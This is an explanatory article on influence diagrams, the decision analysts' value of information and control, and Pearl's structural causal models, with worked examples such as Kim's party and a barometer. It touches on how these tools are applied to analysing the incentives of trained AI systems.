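# Influence diagrams and Pearl's causality as the basis of agent incentive analysis

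## Influence diagrams, policies and incentives: the basic ideas

An influence diagram is a directed graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the decision maker's choices, the relevant uncertain facts and what the decision maker values. Its arrows show how these depend on each other, including what the decision maker will know when choosing. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date their invention of the diagram to the mid-1970s. It replaced the decision tree, which has a separate branch for every possible sequence of choices and chance events. For decades its main users were decision analysts, who help people and firms choose well.

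Since 2019, Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues have combined influence diagrams with the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to work out what an AI system trained towards some objective stands to gain by knowing, responding to or controlling. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe this as an inversion, because the analyst draws the diagram to predict the decision maker's behaviour, whereas Howard and Matheson's successors drew it to improve the decision. The two groups disagree about what such a diagram depicts but build it from the same parts.

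### Nodes and arrows

In *DPL 9 Lab Exercises*, a set of course exercises in decision analysis, Kim is giving a party tomorrow and has to choose between the garden, the porch and the living room. She would enjoy the garden most, but rain would make a party there a disaster. The living room is safe from the weather but less fun, and the porch is a compromise. Suppose also that Kim can read a weather forecast before she decides.

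The influence diagram for her problem has four nodes joined by four arrows. *Weather* and *Forecast* are chance nodes, variables that Kim does not set directly. *Location* is a decision node, a variable whose value she chooses. *Value* is a utility node, a number for how good the outcome is for her, and the analysis assumes she maximises the expected value of that number. In the textbook section *Sequential Decisions*, as in much of the literature, chance nodes are ovals, decision nodes are rectangles and utility nodes are diamonds.

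| Arrow | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weather → Forecast | ordinary | The forecast depends on the weather to come |
| Forecast → Location | information link | Kim will have read the forecast when she chooses |
| Weather → Value | ordinary | Her enjoyment depends on the weather |
| Location → Value | ordinary | Her enjoyment depends on where she holds the party |

An arrow into a decision node is an information link. Unlike other arrows, it shows what the decision maker will have observed by the time she chooses, and it leaves open whether she uses it. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Ross Shachter, a decision analyst at Stanford, warns against reading the arrows into a decision as a list of what the decision "depends upon", since every part of the diagram contributes to a good choice. No arrow runs from *Weather* to *Location*, so Kim must choose before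 she knows whether it will rain. Adding that arrow would let her learn the weather first, as if from a clairvoyant, and the gain in her prospects would be the value of that information.

Ordinary arrows represent, at the least, a claim about probability. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) describes how an analyst elicits them. The decision maker puts the uncertain variables in some order. For each one, she names the earlier variables, which may include decisions, that together tell her as much about it as the whole earlier list would. The analyst draws arrows only from these, so the missing arrows express the commitments. In Kim's diagram, no arrow runs from *Location* to *Weather*, because moving the party indoors does not cause rain. No arrow runs from *Forecast* to *Value*, because a gloomy forecast does not itself spoil her party.

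Arrows into the utility node show what the utility depends on. In a diagram with causal meaning, an arrow into a value node also indicates that the variable at its start directly influences that value, according to *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026). When a diagram has several utility nodes, the decision maker's total utility is usually their sum.

An influence diagram cannot contain a loop, meaning a path of arrows that leads from a node back to itself. The rule makes obvious sense for information links, since Kim cannot learn how the party went before deciding where to hold it. In Shachter's medical example, a patient chooses a treatment, and an arrow from her recovery to that choice would create the same kind of loop.

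The variables in an influence diagram should be defined precisely. Heckerman and Shachter recommend a thought experiment that decision analysts call the clarity test. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who can see the past, present and future could state its value without asking what it meant. For an evening garden party, "weather" is too vague because it could include a shower at dawn, which hardly matters to the party, but "rain falls on the garden between six and midnight" passes.

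*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which concerns ways of getting an AI system to report what it knows, still uses the same chance, decision and utility variables and gives arrows into decisions the same meaning.

### Policies and expected utility

To calculate with the diagram, the analyst assigns each chance node probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing into it, and assigns the utility node a number for every combination of weather and location. The decision node has no rule until someone supplies a policy.

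A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For Kim, who sees only the forecast *f*, it is a function

$$\pi : f \mapsto \text{location}$$

"Garden if the forecast is sunny, indoors if it is rainy" is a policy, and so is "porch, whatever the forecast". With two possible forecasts and three locations, she has nine policies to choose from. The number grows fast with more observations. A yes-or-no decision with five yes-or-no observations has 2³² policies, more than four billion. A policy may also be random, in which case it takes the result of a private coin toss as a further input.

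The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities it leads to, each weighted by its probability. In Kim's problem, with *w* for the weather and *u* for the number in the utility node,

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{w}\sum_{f} P(w)\,P(f \mid w)\,u\big(w, \pi(f)\big)$$

Each term follows the structure of the graph. Chance determines the weather, the weather affects the forecast, the policy maps the forecast to a location, and the weather and location together determine the value.

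An optimal policy π* is one that no other policy beats:

$$EU(\pi^*) \ge EU(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

There may be several.

*Sequential Decisions* uses the same graph for a problem where an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. If the day will be dry, the forecast is sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with 0.2 and rainy with 0.1; if it will rain, these probabilities are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while taking it is worth 20 if the day is dry and 70 if it rains.

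The agent can find the optimal policy by choosing the best action for each forecast separately, without comparing all eight policies. Under a sunny forecast, leaving the umbrella contributes 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 to the expected utility, and taking it contributes 12.95. Under a cloudy forecast, leaving it contributes 14 and taking it contributes 8.05. Under a rainy forecast, leaving it contributes 7 and taking it contributes 14. The optimal policy is therefore to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, which gives an expected utility of 49 + 14 + 14 = 77. Taking it only when the forecast is cloudy gives 64.05, which is less than the 70 the agent gets by ignoring the forecast and never taking the umbrella.

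### d-separation

Many results about influence diagrams rest on d-separation, a test due to Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl that uses only the arrows, not these numbers. It shows whether learning *X* could still tell someone anything about *Y* if they already know the values of certain variables.

The method is to trace every path between *X* and *Y*, ignoring which way the arrows point, and to check whether the known variables block it. A path can pass through an intermediate node in three ways, and Shachter gives an everyday example of each.

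In a **chain**, such as yesterday's stock price → today's price → tomorrow's price, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Yesterday's price helps an investor predict tomorrow's if they haven't seen today's. Once they know today's price, yesterday's adds nothing, because in this model it affects tomorrow's only through today's.

**Fork.** A coin's bias affects the results of both its spins (first spin ← bias → second spin). Many coins favour one side when spun on a table, so someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about it from the first spin and better predict the second. If they already know the bias exactly, the first spin doesn't improve their prediction. Here too, knowing the middle node blocks the path.

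In a **collider**, two arrows meet at the middle node, as in cold → sneezing ← cat allergy. If we don't know whether a person is sneezing, learning that she has a cold doesn't change the probability that a cat is setting off her allergy. Now suppose she starts to sneeze at a friend's house and fears a cold. She notices scratches on the furniture and infers that there is a cat, which makes a cold less likely. A collider blocks a path unless we know the middle node or one of its effects, such as a companion's report that she sneezed.

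A set of known variables d-separates *X* from *Y* if it blocks every path between them. One blocked path is not enough.

Intuition tends to fail with colliders, and they matter for decisions because a decision node with several information links is itself a collider. An Alignment Forum post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrates this with Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has come. To find out whether an observation could help him, the analyst treats his decision and his other observations as known and looks for an open path from that observation to his utility, which here is how green the grass is.

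There is an open path from the forecast back to the weather and forward to the grass, because the weather is a fork that Mr Jones has not observed. Two paths lead from the newspaper to the grass, and both are blocked. The first goes through the sprinkler decision, which is the known middle of a chain. The second goes from the newspaper to the sprinkler decision, then through the forecast and the weather to the grass. The sprinkler decision is a collider on this path, since the arrows from the newspaper and the forecast meet there, and because it is known, it does not block the path. The forecast does block it, because it is the known middle of a chain. The newspaper therefore cannot help Mr Jones, whatever the probabilities.

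As in the lawn example, the path *Forecast* ← *Weather* → *Value* is open, so Kim may benefit from reading the forecast. If she could see tomorrow's weather, that path would be closed and the forecast would be useless to her.

If d-separation holds, *X* carries no information about *Y* under any probabilities that fit the graph. If it fails, *X* may carry some. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two spun coins match. Both spins have arrows into the prize, but if both coins are fair, seeing one leaves the chance of winning at exactly one half. From the arrows alone, we can therefore conclude that something is impossible or possible, but not that it is certain or strong.

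### What "incentive" means

In this literature, an incentive is a property of the decision problem, whereas in ordinary speech it is a bonus, a threat, or the pull a person feels towards either. It is a fact about what the best policies for that problem have in common, or about how much better the best policy could do if the problem were slightly different. Everitt, Carey and colleagues distinguish four kinds, based on what an agent would gain from observing, what it would gain from setting, what its decision responds to, and what it can use as a means to its utility.

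In the umbrella problem, the only optimal policy is to take the umbrella when the forecast is rainy and leave it otherwise. An agent that ignores the forecast gets 70 instead of 77, so an agent that does as well as possible must let its decision depend on the forecast. This is an incentive to respond to the forecast. It comes from the problem and not from the agent's desires, so it applies equally to a person, a thermostat-like device or a trained neural network, whether or not they want to stay dry.

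Predicting behaviour from an incentive requires the further assumption that the agent does nearly the best it can. Everitt, Fox and colleagues consider it an advantage that the analysis does not require a full understanding of the system's internal workings. They also say that incentives are only some of the forces that shape behaviour. Others include limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. The assumption must also hold in altered circumstances. For example, measuring what the weather report is worth to Mr Jones means comparing how he fares with and without it, which makes sense only if he would adapt sensibly to each situation.

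A graph without its functions and probabilities can show only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* says that a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces it. Kim's graph admits an incentive to respond to the forecast, but she has no such incentive if her local forecaster simply guesses, even though the graph is the same.

### What does the diagram describe?

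This leaves open whether the arrows represent Kim's beliefs or causal relationships. Shachter points out that an analyst can reverse the arrow from *Weather* to *Forecast*, recompute the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and get a diagram of the same decision problem. The analyst has to do this before redrawing the problem as a decision tree. The reversed diagram describes Kim's beliefs equally well, but it is wrong about how the world works, because it implies that tampering with the forecast would change the weather.

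Researchers differ on what the diagram represents. Ronald Howard treats it as a record of the decision maker's knowledge. According to an appendix published by O'Reilly, he prefers the word "relevance" to "influence" because an arrow means that knowledge of one uncertain event bears on knowledge of another. Judea Pearl holds that the arrows of a causal model describe how the world produces each variable from its direct causes, and so what would happen if someone intervened. Everitt, Carey and colleagues treat the diagram as a tool for a system's designers, who draw the environment and the objective to predict what a system trained in that setting will seek. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argue that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whether or not anyone drew one.

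## The decision analysts' view: the diagram states what the decision maker knows

Ronald Howard held that an influence diagram records what a decision maker knows. This view grew out of an earlier question about how much she should pay to know more. Howard worked at Stanford University and at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation. According to INFORMS's biography *Ron Howard* (2026), he coined the phrase "decision analysis" for methods of engineering good decisions.

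### The price of knowledge

Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984) collects the main papers of the Stanford school, including Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). That paper starts from Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures the information in a message by probabilities alone. By that measure, losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally probable. Howard thought that a decision maker needs a measure that also takes account of consequences, and he proposed to value information by how much it improves the expected result of a decision.

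His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its competitors' lowest bid anywhere between 0 and 2. If the company bids *b* (between 0 and 2), it wins with probability 1 − *b*/2, and its average profit when it wins is *b* − 1/2. Its expected profit is therefore

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{b}{2}\right)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is highest at *b* = 5/4, where it comes to 27/96.

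Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before the company bids. If she reveals the company's own cost, the expected profit rises only to 28/96. If she reveals the competitors' lowest bid, it rises to 54/96. Knowing the competitors' bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then either win by bidding just below it or stay out. Knowing both quantities gives 56/96, a gain of 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains.

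No such clairvoyant exists, but her price is an upper limit on what real information is worth, so the company should pay its accountants less than 1/96 to study its costs. Howard compares her to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers judge real ones.

### Why the diagram replaced the tree

The influence diagram came from a computing project. In June 1974, Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began work under a $155,000 contract with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with James Matheson as principal investigator. SRI's progress report, *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, lists two aims for the project. The first was to find a general way of characterising decision problems, on which computer aids could be built, and the second was to move SRI's existing decision-tree program to two other computers. The final report followed in May 1976. Daniel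 Owen, an SRI analyst, recalled in a 1978 talk that the idea arose from the need to communicate the structure of a decision problem to a computer. By then he and his colleagues were using the diagrams mostly to communicate with each other and with clients.

Howard and Matheson's paper has a 1981 copyright. The journal *Decision Analysis* reprinted it as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*, in the same issue as their retrospective. In the retrospective, they wrote that the diagram had replaced "awkward manipulations of decision trees".

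A decision tree is awkward because of the order in which it requires probabilities. It sets out events in the order the decision maker meets them. For Kim, who is choosing where to hold her party, that order is the forecast, the location, then the weather. To fill in the tree, she needs the probability of each forecast and the probability of sun given each forecast, and she is unlikely to know either. She may instead know how often it is sunny at this time of year and how often the forecaster is right. Someone then has to use Bayes' rule to convert these numbers into the ones on the tree. With *n* uncertain variables, there are *n*! orders in which to give the probabilities. These are logically equivalent, but some are much easier for a person to supply.

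Trees also grow quickly. Kim's tree has twelve endpoints, from two forecasts, three locations and two kinds of weather. Each further yes-or-no event on all its branches doubles that number but adds only one node to the diagram.

In an influence diagram, Kim can give her probabilities in whatever order suits her, because the information links separately record what she will know when she decides. A computer can then convert the probabilities to the order needed to solve the decision. Howard and Matheson also point out that different people can fill in different parts of the diagram. An executive may know that sales depend on price and leave her staff to work out by how much.

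### Relevance to a person

The argument for treating the arrows as a record of knowledge begins with the definition of independence. Howard and Matheson write *S* for everything that the person giving the probabilities knows. Two variables *x* and *y* are independent for that person if

$$P(x \mid y, S) = P(x \mid S)$$

so that learning *y* would not change her probability for *x*. Every probability in the diagram has this *S* behind it. Independence therefore "depends on the state of information possessed by the assessor", in Howard and Matheson's words.

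They illustrate this with the sum *c* = *a* + *b*. Mathematically, *c* depends on both *a* and *b*. Someone who knows *a* can learn about *c* only from *b*, so her diagram needs only the arrow from *b*. Someone who knows *b* but not *a* needs only the arrow from *a*. The two diagrams differ, but both are correct.

Owen's interviews with clients worked the same way. In his example, an executive has to decide how much to expand his factory. Owen asks which quantity the executive would most like to know to reduce his uncertainty about cash flow in a given year, and the executive says revenue. Owen then asks what else would help once he knew revenue, and the executive says costs. They continue backwards from cash flow until the diagram covers what matters. The diagram leaves out the size of the market because this executive can already predict it, but a less well-informed executive would have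 to include it.

Owen's finished diagram also has an arrow from a competitor's unit cost to the unit cost of the executive's planned factory. The competitor runs a factory of similar design, so its costs are evidence about the new factory's costs, though they do not cause them. To decide well, the executive needs to know how strong that evidence is, and he can judge this without knowing what makes factories of that design cheap or expensive.

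A missing arrow also reflects what the decision maker believes. In Howard's used-car problem, there is no arrow from the buyer's choice of test to the condition of the car, because the buyer trusts the seller not to swap the car after learning which test it will get. A more suspicious buyer would draw that arrow.

A diagram of someone's beliefs can still be wrong, so it has to be checked against evidence. Shachter describes a model of contract bidding, published in 1956, that analysts accepted for years. It assumed that a company that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the value of a contract from its competitors' bids. But each bid reflects the bidder's estimate of the same contract, so winning suggests that the winner's estimate was too high. Oil companies paid many extra millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake by studying actual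 bids and corrected the model in 1971. A decision analyst can describe the mistake without mentioning causes, as a failure to see that competitors' bids were relevant to the contract's value.

### The clairvoyant and the wizard

An adapted version of Kim's party problem, with values in dollars, shows how decision analysts price information and control. Suppose Kim thinks the probability of sun is 0.4 and is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payoff.

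| Location | Sun (0.4) | Rain (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Porch | 90 | 20 | 48 |
| Living room | 40 | 50 | 46 |

If she learns nothing more, she should choose the porch, with an expected value of 48.

Now suppose the clairvoyant will tell Kim the weather before she chooses. If the answer is sun, she will choose the garden and get 100. If it is rain, she will choose the living room and get 50. Before she hears the answer, her expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The information is worth 70 − 48 = 22, which is the most Kim should pay for it. With this information she never uses the porch, which was the best choice only because she did not know the weather.

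An imperfect forecast is worth less. If it is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, her expected value is 59.2 and the forecast is worth 59.2 − 48 = 11.2.

According to *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, a chapter of a handbook for managers, decision analysts traditionally pair the clairvoyant with a wizard who can perform one miracle. If the wizard makes the sun shine, Kim holds the party in the garden and gets 100, so the value of control over the weather is 100 − 48 = 52. The wizard is worth more to Kim than the clairvoyant because he can prevent the rain instead of only warning her about it.

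The same chapter claims that neither information nor control has any value to someone who is unwilling to change her decision. This is true of information. Howard and Matheson give the example of a regulator who must ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer. Perfect knowledge of people's exposure to it would be worth $0.4 million, but an imperfect exposure test is worth nothing because restricting the chemical remains the best choice whatever the result. The claim is false of control, because the wizard would raise Kim's expected value from 48 to 90 even if she had already committed herself to the porch.

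Matheson treated both values together in a 1990 chapter, *Using Influence Diagrams to Value Information and Control*. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (2005) extends and corrects the calculation for control and covers imperfect interventions. It warns that perfect control can be very valuable while slightly imperfect control is worth little, so an analyst who considers only the perfect case may give bad advice. For Kim the value falls less sharply. Suppose the wizard's spell works half the time and otherwise leaves the weather to chance, and she must choose the location before she knows whether it worked. The probability of sun is then 0.7, the garden is worth 70, and the wizard is worth 22, the same as the clairvoyant.

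Kim can work out the value of the forecast from her probabilities alone. To value the wizard, she also needs to know what his intervention would change, which she cannot work out from those probabilities. Shachter accepts that a decision maker's belief about the effect of her own choice is causal. Howard and Matheson likewise say that the information links follow cause and effect, and that only the arrows into chance nodes have a partly arbitrary direction.

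### Solving a diagram by removing its nodes

At first, analysts converted an influence diagram into a decision tree to solve it. In 1986 Ross Shachter published a method, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, that works on the diagram directly. It removes one node at a time, without changing the value of the best policy, until only the utility node is left. Four operations do most of the work:

- **Deleting a barren node.** A chance or decision node with no arrows leading out of it cannot affect the utility, so the method deletes it.
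- **Averaging out a chance node.** If a chance node's only arrow leads to the utility node, the method replaces the utilities with their averages over that node's values.
- **Maximising over a decision node.** If a decision node's only arrow leads to the utility node, and the decision maker will know everything else that the utility depends on, the method picks the best option for each thing she might observe and records it as her policy.
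- **Reversing an arrow.** The method turns round an arrow between two chance nodes and recalculates their probabilities with Bayes' rule.

In Kim's diagram with the 80% forecast, the method must first reverse the arrow from the weather to the forecast. It cannot begin with the decision, because the utility depends on the weather, which she will not know when she chooses. It also cannot average out the weather yet, because the weather has a second arrow, to the forecast. The probability of a sunny forecast is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sun is 0.32/0.44 = 0.727 after a sunny forecast and 0.08/0.56 = 0.143 after a rainy one.

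Now the weather's only arrow leads to the utility node, so the method can average it out. The utility then depends on the location and the forecast:

| Location | Sunny forecast | Rainy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 72.7 | 14.3 |
| Porch | 70.9 | 30.0 |
| Living room | 42.7 | 48.6 |

Kim will know the forecast when she chooses, so the method can maximise over her decision by taking the highest number in each column. The resulting policy is to use the garden after a sunny forecast and the living room after a rainy one. Averaging over the forecast, the only remaining variable, gives 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 48.6 = 59.2.

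The same procedure gives the value of information, which is the difference between the answers for two diagrams. Deleting the information link from the forecast to the decision makes the forecast a barren node, and the answer is 48. If the analyst instead adds a link from the weather to the decision, the answer is 70.

The method cannot reverse an arrow if a second directed path leads from its start to its end, because that would create a loop. Reversing an arrow also gives each of its two nodes arrows from the other's direct predecessors. In Shachter's example, the result of an HIV test depends on whether the patient has the infection and on which type of test she took. Reversing the arrow between infection and result adds an arrow from the type of test to the infection. The new arrow is there because someone who has seen the result needs to know how reliable that type of test is to judge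 how likely the infection is, not because the type of test causes infection.

### No forgetting

When there are several decisions, Shachter's method also assumes no forgetting: at each decision, the decision maker remembers all her earlier decisions and everything she knew when she made them. If *d₁*, *d₂* and so on are her decisions in order, and Pa(*dᵢ*) is the set of nodes with arrows into decision *dᵢ*, the rule is

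$$\mathrm{Pa}(d_{i-1}) \cup \{d_{i-1}\} \subseteq \mathrm{Pa}(d_i)$$

Analysts often leave these arrows out of the drawing because the reader can infer them.

One of Shachter's examples is a patient who may have herpes encephalitis, an infection of the brain. She decides whether to have a biopsy, and later whether to take a drug with serious side effects. Under the rule, when she decides about the drug, she still knows whether she had the biopsy and what it showed.

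The method needs the rule because it works backwards from the last decision. To find the best treatment for each situation, it has to assume the patient knows what she decided about the biopsy. If she might have forgotten, she would have to choose the biopsy and the treatment together, since the best treatment would depend on the forgotten decision. Howard and Matheson show that a diagram can be converted into a decision tree if its decisions come in a single order and satisfy no forgetting. Without these conditions, a diagram can represent several people who share the same background knowledge but observe different things.

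A decision maker who remembers everything may not need to use all of it. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions, the current state contains all the past information relevant to the next decision, so the decision maker can ignore the earlier states it remembers.

### Advice and prediction

The method shows Kim what to do, given her own probabilities and values, but does not predict that she will do it. In the used-car problem, Howard calls the buyer's choice a good decision because it follows from logic and what the buyer knew, whether or not the car turns out to be bad. By the same standard, if Kim ignores the analysis and uses the porch after a sunny forecast, she makes a worse decision but does not refute the diagram. People would have little need of the analysis if they already chose as it recommends, and Howard and Matheson's collection also reprints papers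 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the errors people make in judging probabilities and making choices.

A decision analyst usually treats other people's choices as uncertain. Shachter draws two diagrams of a medical screening test. In the patient's diagram, the treatment is a decision node. In the diagram of the doctor who offers the test, the treatment is a chance node, because the patient will choose it. The doctor has to supply a probability for each treatment, and the method does not derive those probabilities from what the patient wants.

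Howard ran into this limit in the used-car problem. The buyer, Joe, has paid a mechanic to inspect a car. Before the mechanic reports, a stranger who knows for certain whether the car is good or bad considers when to sell Joe that information. It is worth $10.13 to Joe now. The stranger expects it to be worth $9.28 to Joe after the report if the car is good, and $13.55 if it is bad, so he should sell now if the car is good and wait if it is bad. But if Joe works this out, he can tell from the timing of the offer whether the car is good, without paying for the information. The stranger would then have to randomise his timing, and Joe would have to allow for that in turn. Howard ends the analysis there, saying that he will "give up trying to help Joe at this point".

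## Pearl's view: the diagram states how the world works

Kim needs a causal model to put a price on the wizard, and Judea Pearl's theory supplies one. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) describes a network of causal arrows as a model of the mechanisms in the environment rather than of the reasoning process.

Owen drew an arrow between the unit costs of two similar factories because one cost was evidence about the other. On Pearl's reading, arrows would instead run from the factories' shared design to both costs. Like Howard and other decision analysts, Pearl treats probabilities as degrees of belief in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*.

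### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of:

- a set of variables that the model explains;
- a noise term for each variable, which stands for everything relevant that the model leaves out;
- a function for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and its noise term;
- a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of each other.

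If Pa(*X*) is the set of direct causes of *X* and *N* is its noise term, then

$$X = f_X\big(\mathrm{Pa}(X), N_X\big)$$

The functions cannot form a loop. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms, so anyone who knew their values could calculate every variable. Pearl traces the idea of one equation per mechanism to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921 and to later work in economics.

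A simple model has three variables: air pressure, a barometer and a storm. The pressure is low with probability 0.3, and the barometer falls exactly when the pressure is low. A storm comes with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it is not. The storm can be written as a function of the pressure and a noise term, the roll of a fair ten-sided die, which stands for the wind, the humidity and whatever else affects storms. If the pressure is low, a storm comes when the die shows 8 or less. If it is not low, a storm comes only when the die shows 1. The graph has two arrows, from pressure to barometer and from pressure to storm.

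An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into *X*.

### Seeing and doing

If Kim sees the barometer fall, she can infer that the pressure is low, so the chance of a storm is 0.8. Now suppose her nephew forces the needle down. The rule "the barometer falls when the pressure is low" no longer operates, and the needle's position carries no news about the pressure, which is still low with probability 0.3. The chance of a storm is

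$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

which is what it was before he touched the barometer.

The same calculation works for any such model. With *l* for pressure, *b* for the barometer and *s* for the storm, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

$$P(l, b, s) = P(l)\,P(b \mid l)\,P(s \mid l)$$

If Kim sees the barometer fall, we keep all three factors, drop the cases where it doesn't fall, and rescale the rest. If she forces it down, we instead delete the factor *P*(*b* | *l*) and keep the other two. An intervention can therefore affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. Observing a variable and setting it sometimes give the same probabilities, as they do for pressure, which has no causes in this model. A storm has probability 0.8 whether Kim observes low pressure or a machine creates it.

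Confusing the two would lead to absurd decisions. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an action as

$$EU(x) = \sum_y P\big(y \mid do(x)\big)\,U(y)$$

and complains that decision theorists have studied the utilities closely and paid little attention to the probabilities. If an agent put the ordinary conditional probability *P*(*y* | *x*) in the formula, it would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. In the example, holding the needle up would appear to cut the risk from 0.31 to 0.1. By the same reasoning, patients would stay away from the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill.

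### Soft interventions

The nephew's intervention fixes the barometer at one value. A **soft intervention** replaces a variable's function with another, which may still depend on the variable's causes. Everitt and colleagues write this as replacing *f* with a function *g* of the same inputs. One of Pearl's examples is covering a pavement with a tent. Rain no longer makes the pavement wet, but a sprinkler under the tent still would.

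Suppose someone swaps Kim's barometer for a cheap one, which falls with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.2 when it is not. Storms are as common as before. The new barometer falls with probability 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and it falls before a storm with probability 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.23. Seeing it fall therefore raises the chance of a storm to only 0.23/0.41 ≈ 0.56.

### Potential responses and nested counterfactuals

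Interventions also give a precise meaning to "what would have happened". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online. Doing so affects students' test results both directly and by changing how many attend. The **potential response** of attendance is the value attendance would take under the intervention, with every noise term unchanged. The actual and hypothetical outcomes therefore involve the same students, with the same illnesses and the same exam.

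In an invented example with 100 students, 80 attend when the lecture is offline and 50 when it is online. The average mark is 40, plus 0.4 for each student who attends, plus 5 if the lecture is online, because students can replay the recording. The lecture is in fact offline, so the average mark is 40 + 32 = 72. The average mark's potential response to going online is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65.

The fall of 7 marks mixes two effects. To separate them, Carey and colleagues ask what the test results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been online. With *T* for test results, *A* for attendance and *l* for "online", they write this as

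$$T_{A_l}$$

and calculate it in two steps. First, work out attendance under do(*L* = *l*), which gives 50. Then set attendance to 50 and leave the lecture offline, which gives 40 + 20 = 60. This is a **nested counterfactual**, because the value that the second intervention imposes is itself the result of a hypothetical intervention.

The difference between this value and the actual one, 60 − 72 = −12, is the *natural indirect effect* of going online through attendance. When there is noise, the effect is the average of that difference. The direct effect is positive, since the average mark would rise by 5 to 77 if the lecture went online and attendance stayed at 80. The two effects sum to the total effect here because these functions are additive, but they might not if, for example, a recording helped only those who missed the lecture.

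No one can observe the nested quantity in a single lecture, because a lecture is either online or offline. But since the noise terms are independent, the lecturer can estimate its average from two experiments. In one, she puts lectures online and records attendance. In the other, she keeps them offline, sets attendance at different levels and records the marks.

Natural indirect effects matter for incentives because they measure what a decision achieves through a particular variable. Carey and colleagues point out that their control incentive, an early form of the instrumental control incentive, means that under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect on utility through that variable. Everitt and colleagues use the same construction for a system that recommends posts, asking how often a user would click on the usual post if the user held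 the opinions that a different post would have produced.

### Three levels of question

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) sort questions into three levels, associated with seeing, doing and imagining, which they call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. The barometer model gives an example of each.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | The barometer has fallen. How likely is a storm? | 0.8 |
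| Intervention (doing) | If someone forces the barometer down, how likely is a storm? | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | The pressure was low and a storm came. How likely is it that a storm would have come anyway, had the pressure not been low? | 0.125 |

The third answer takes three steps. First, since a storm came under low pressure, the die must have shown a number from 1 to 8. Second, we replace the function for pressure with "not low". Third, a storm would then have come only if the die showed 1, which is one of the eight remaining numbers, so the probability of a storm is 1/8.

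Data from one level do not in general settle questions at the next. A rival forecaster might believe that the barometer controls the pressure and the pressure controls storms, so that her graph is barometer → pressure → storm. If her model has the barometer fall with probability 0.3, and the pressure low exactly when it falls, it reproduces every probability that Kim could collect by watching. Yet in her model, forcing the needle down raises the chance of a storm to 0.8. No number of weather records can decide between her model and Kim's, but forcing the needle down and checking whether the pressure drops would.

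Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1990 that two graphs fit the same sets of observed probabilities if and only if they directly connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between variables that are not directly connected. Both weather graphs connect pressure to the barometer and to the storm, and neither has a collider.

A similar gap separates the second level from the third. The storm function could be changed so that, when the pressure is not low, a storm comes if the die shows 10 instead of 1. The probability of a storm in that case would still be 0.1, so no observation or experiment on these variables could distinguish the two functions. But the counterfactual answer would change from 0.125 to 0, because a die that showed 8 or less cannot have shown 10. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) makes the general point that a causal graph with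 conditional probabilities gives such counterfactuals a range of probabilities, while a model with functions gives each a single probability. The same gaps limit what an observer can infer about an agent whose causal model is unknown.

Knowledge of the graph can close the first gap without an experiment. In another of Pearl's examples, the season affects both rain and whether a sprinkler is on, and rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement wet. Suppose nobody recorded the season. The effect of turning on the sprinkler is still

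$$P(\text{wet} \mid do(\text{on})) = \sum_{r} P(\text{wet} \mid \text{on}, r)\,P(r)$$

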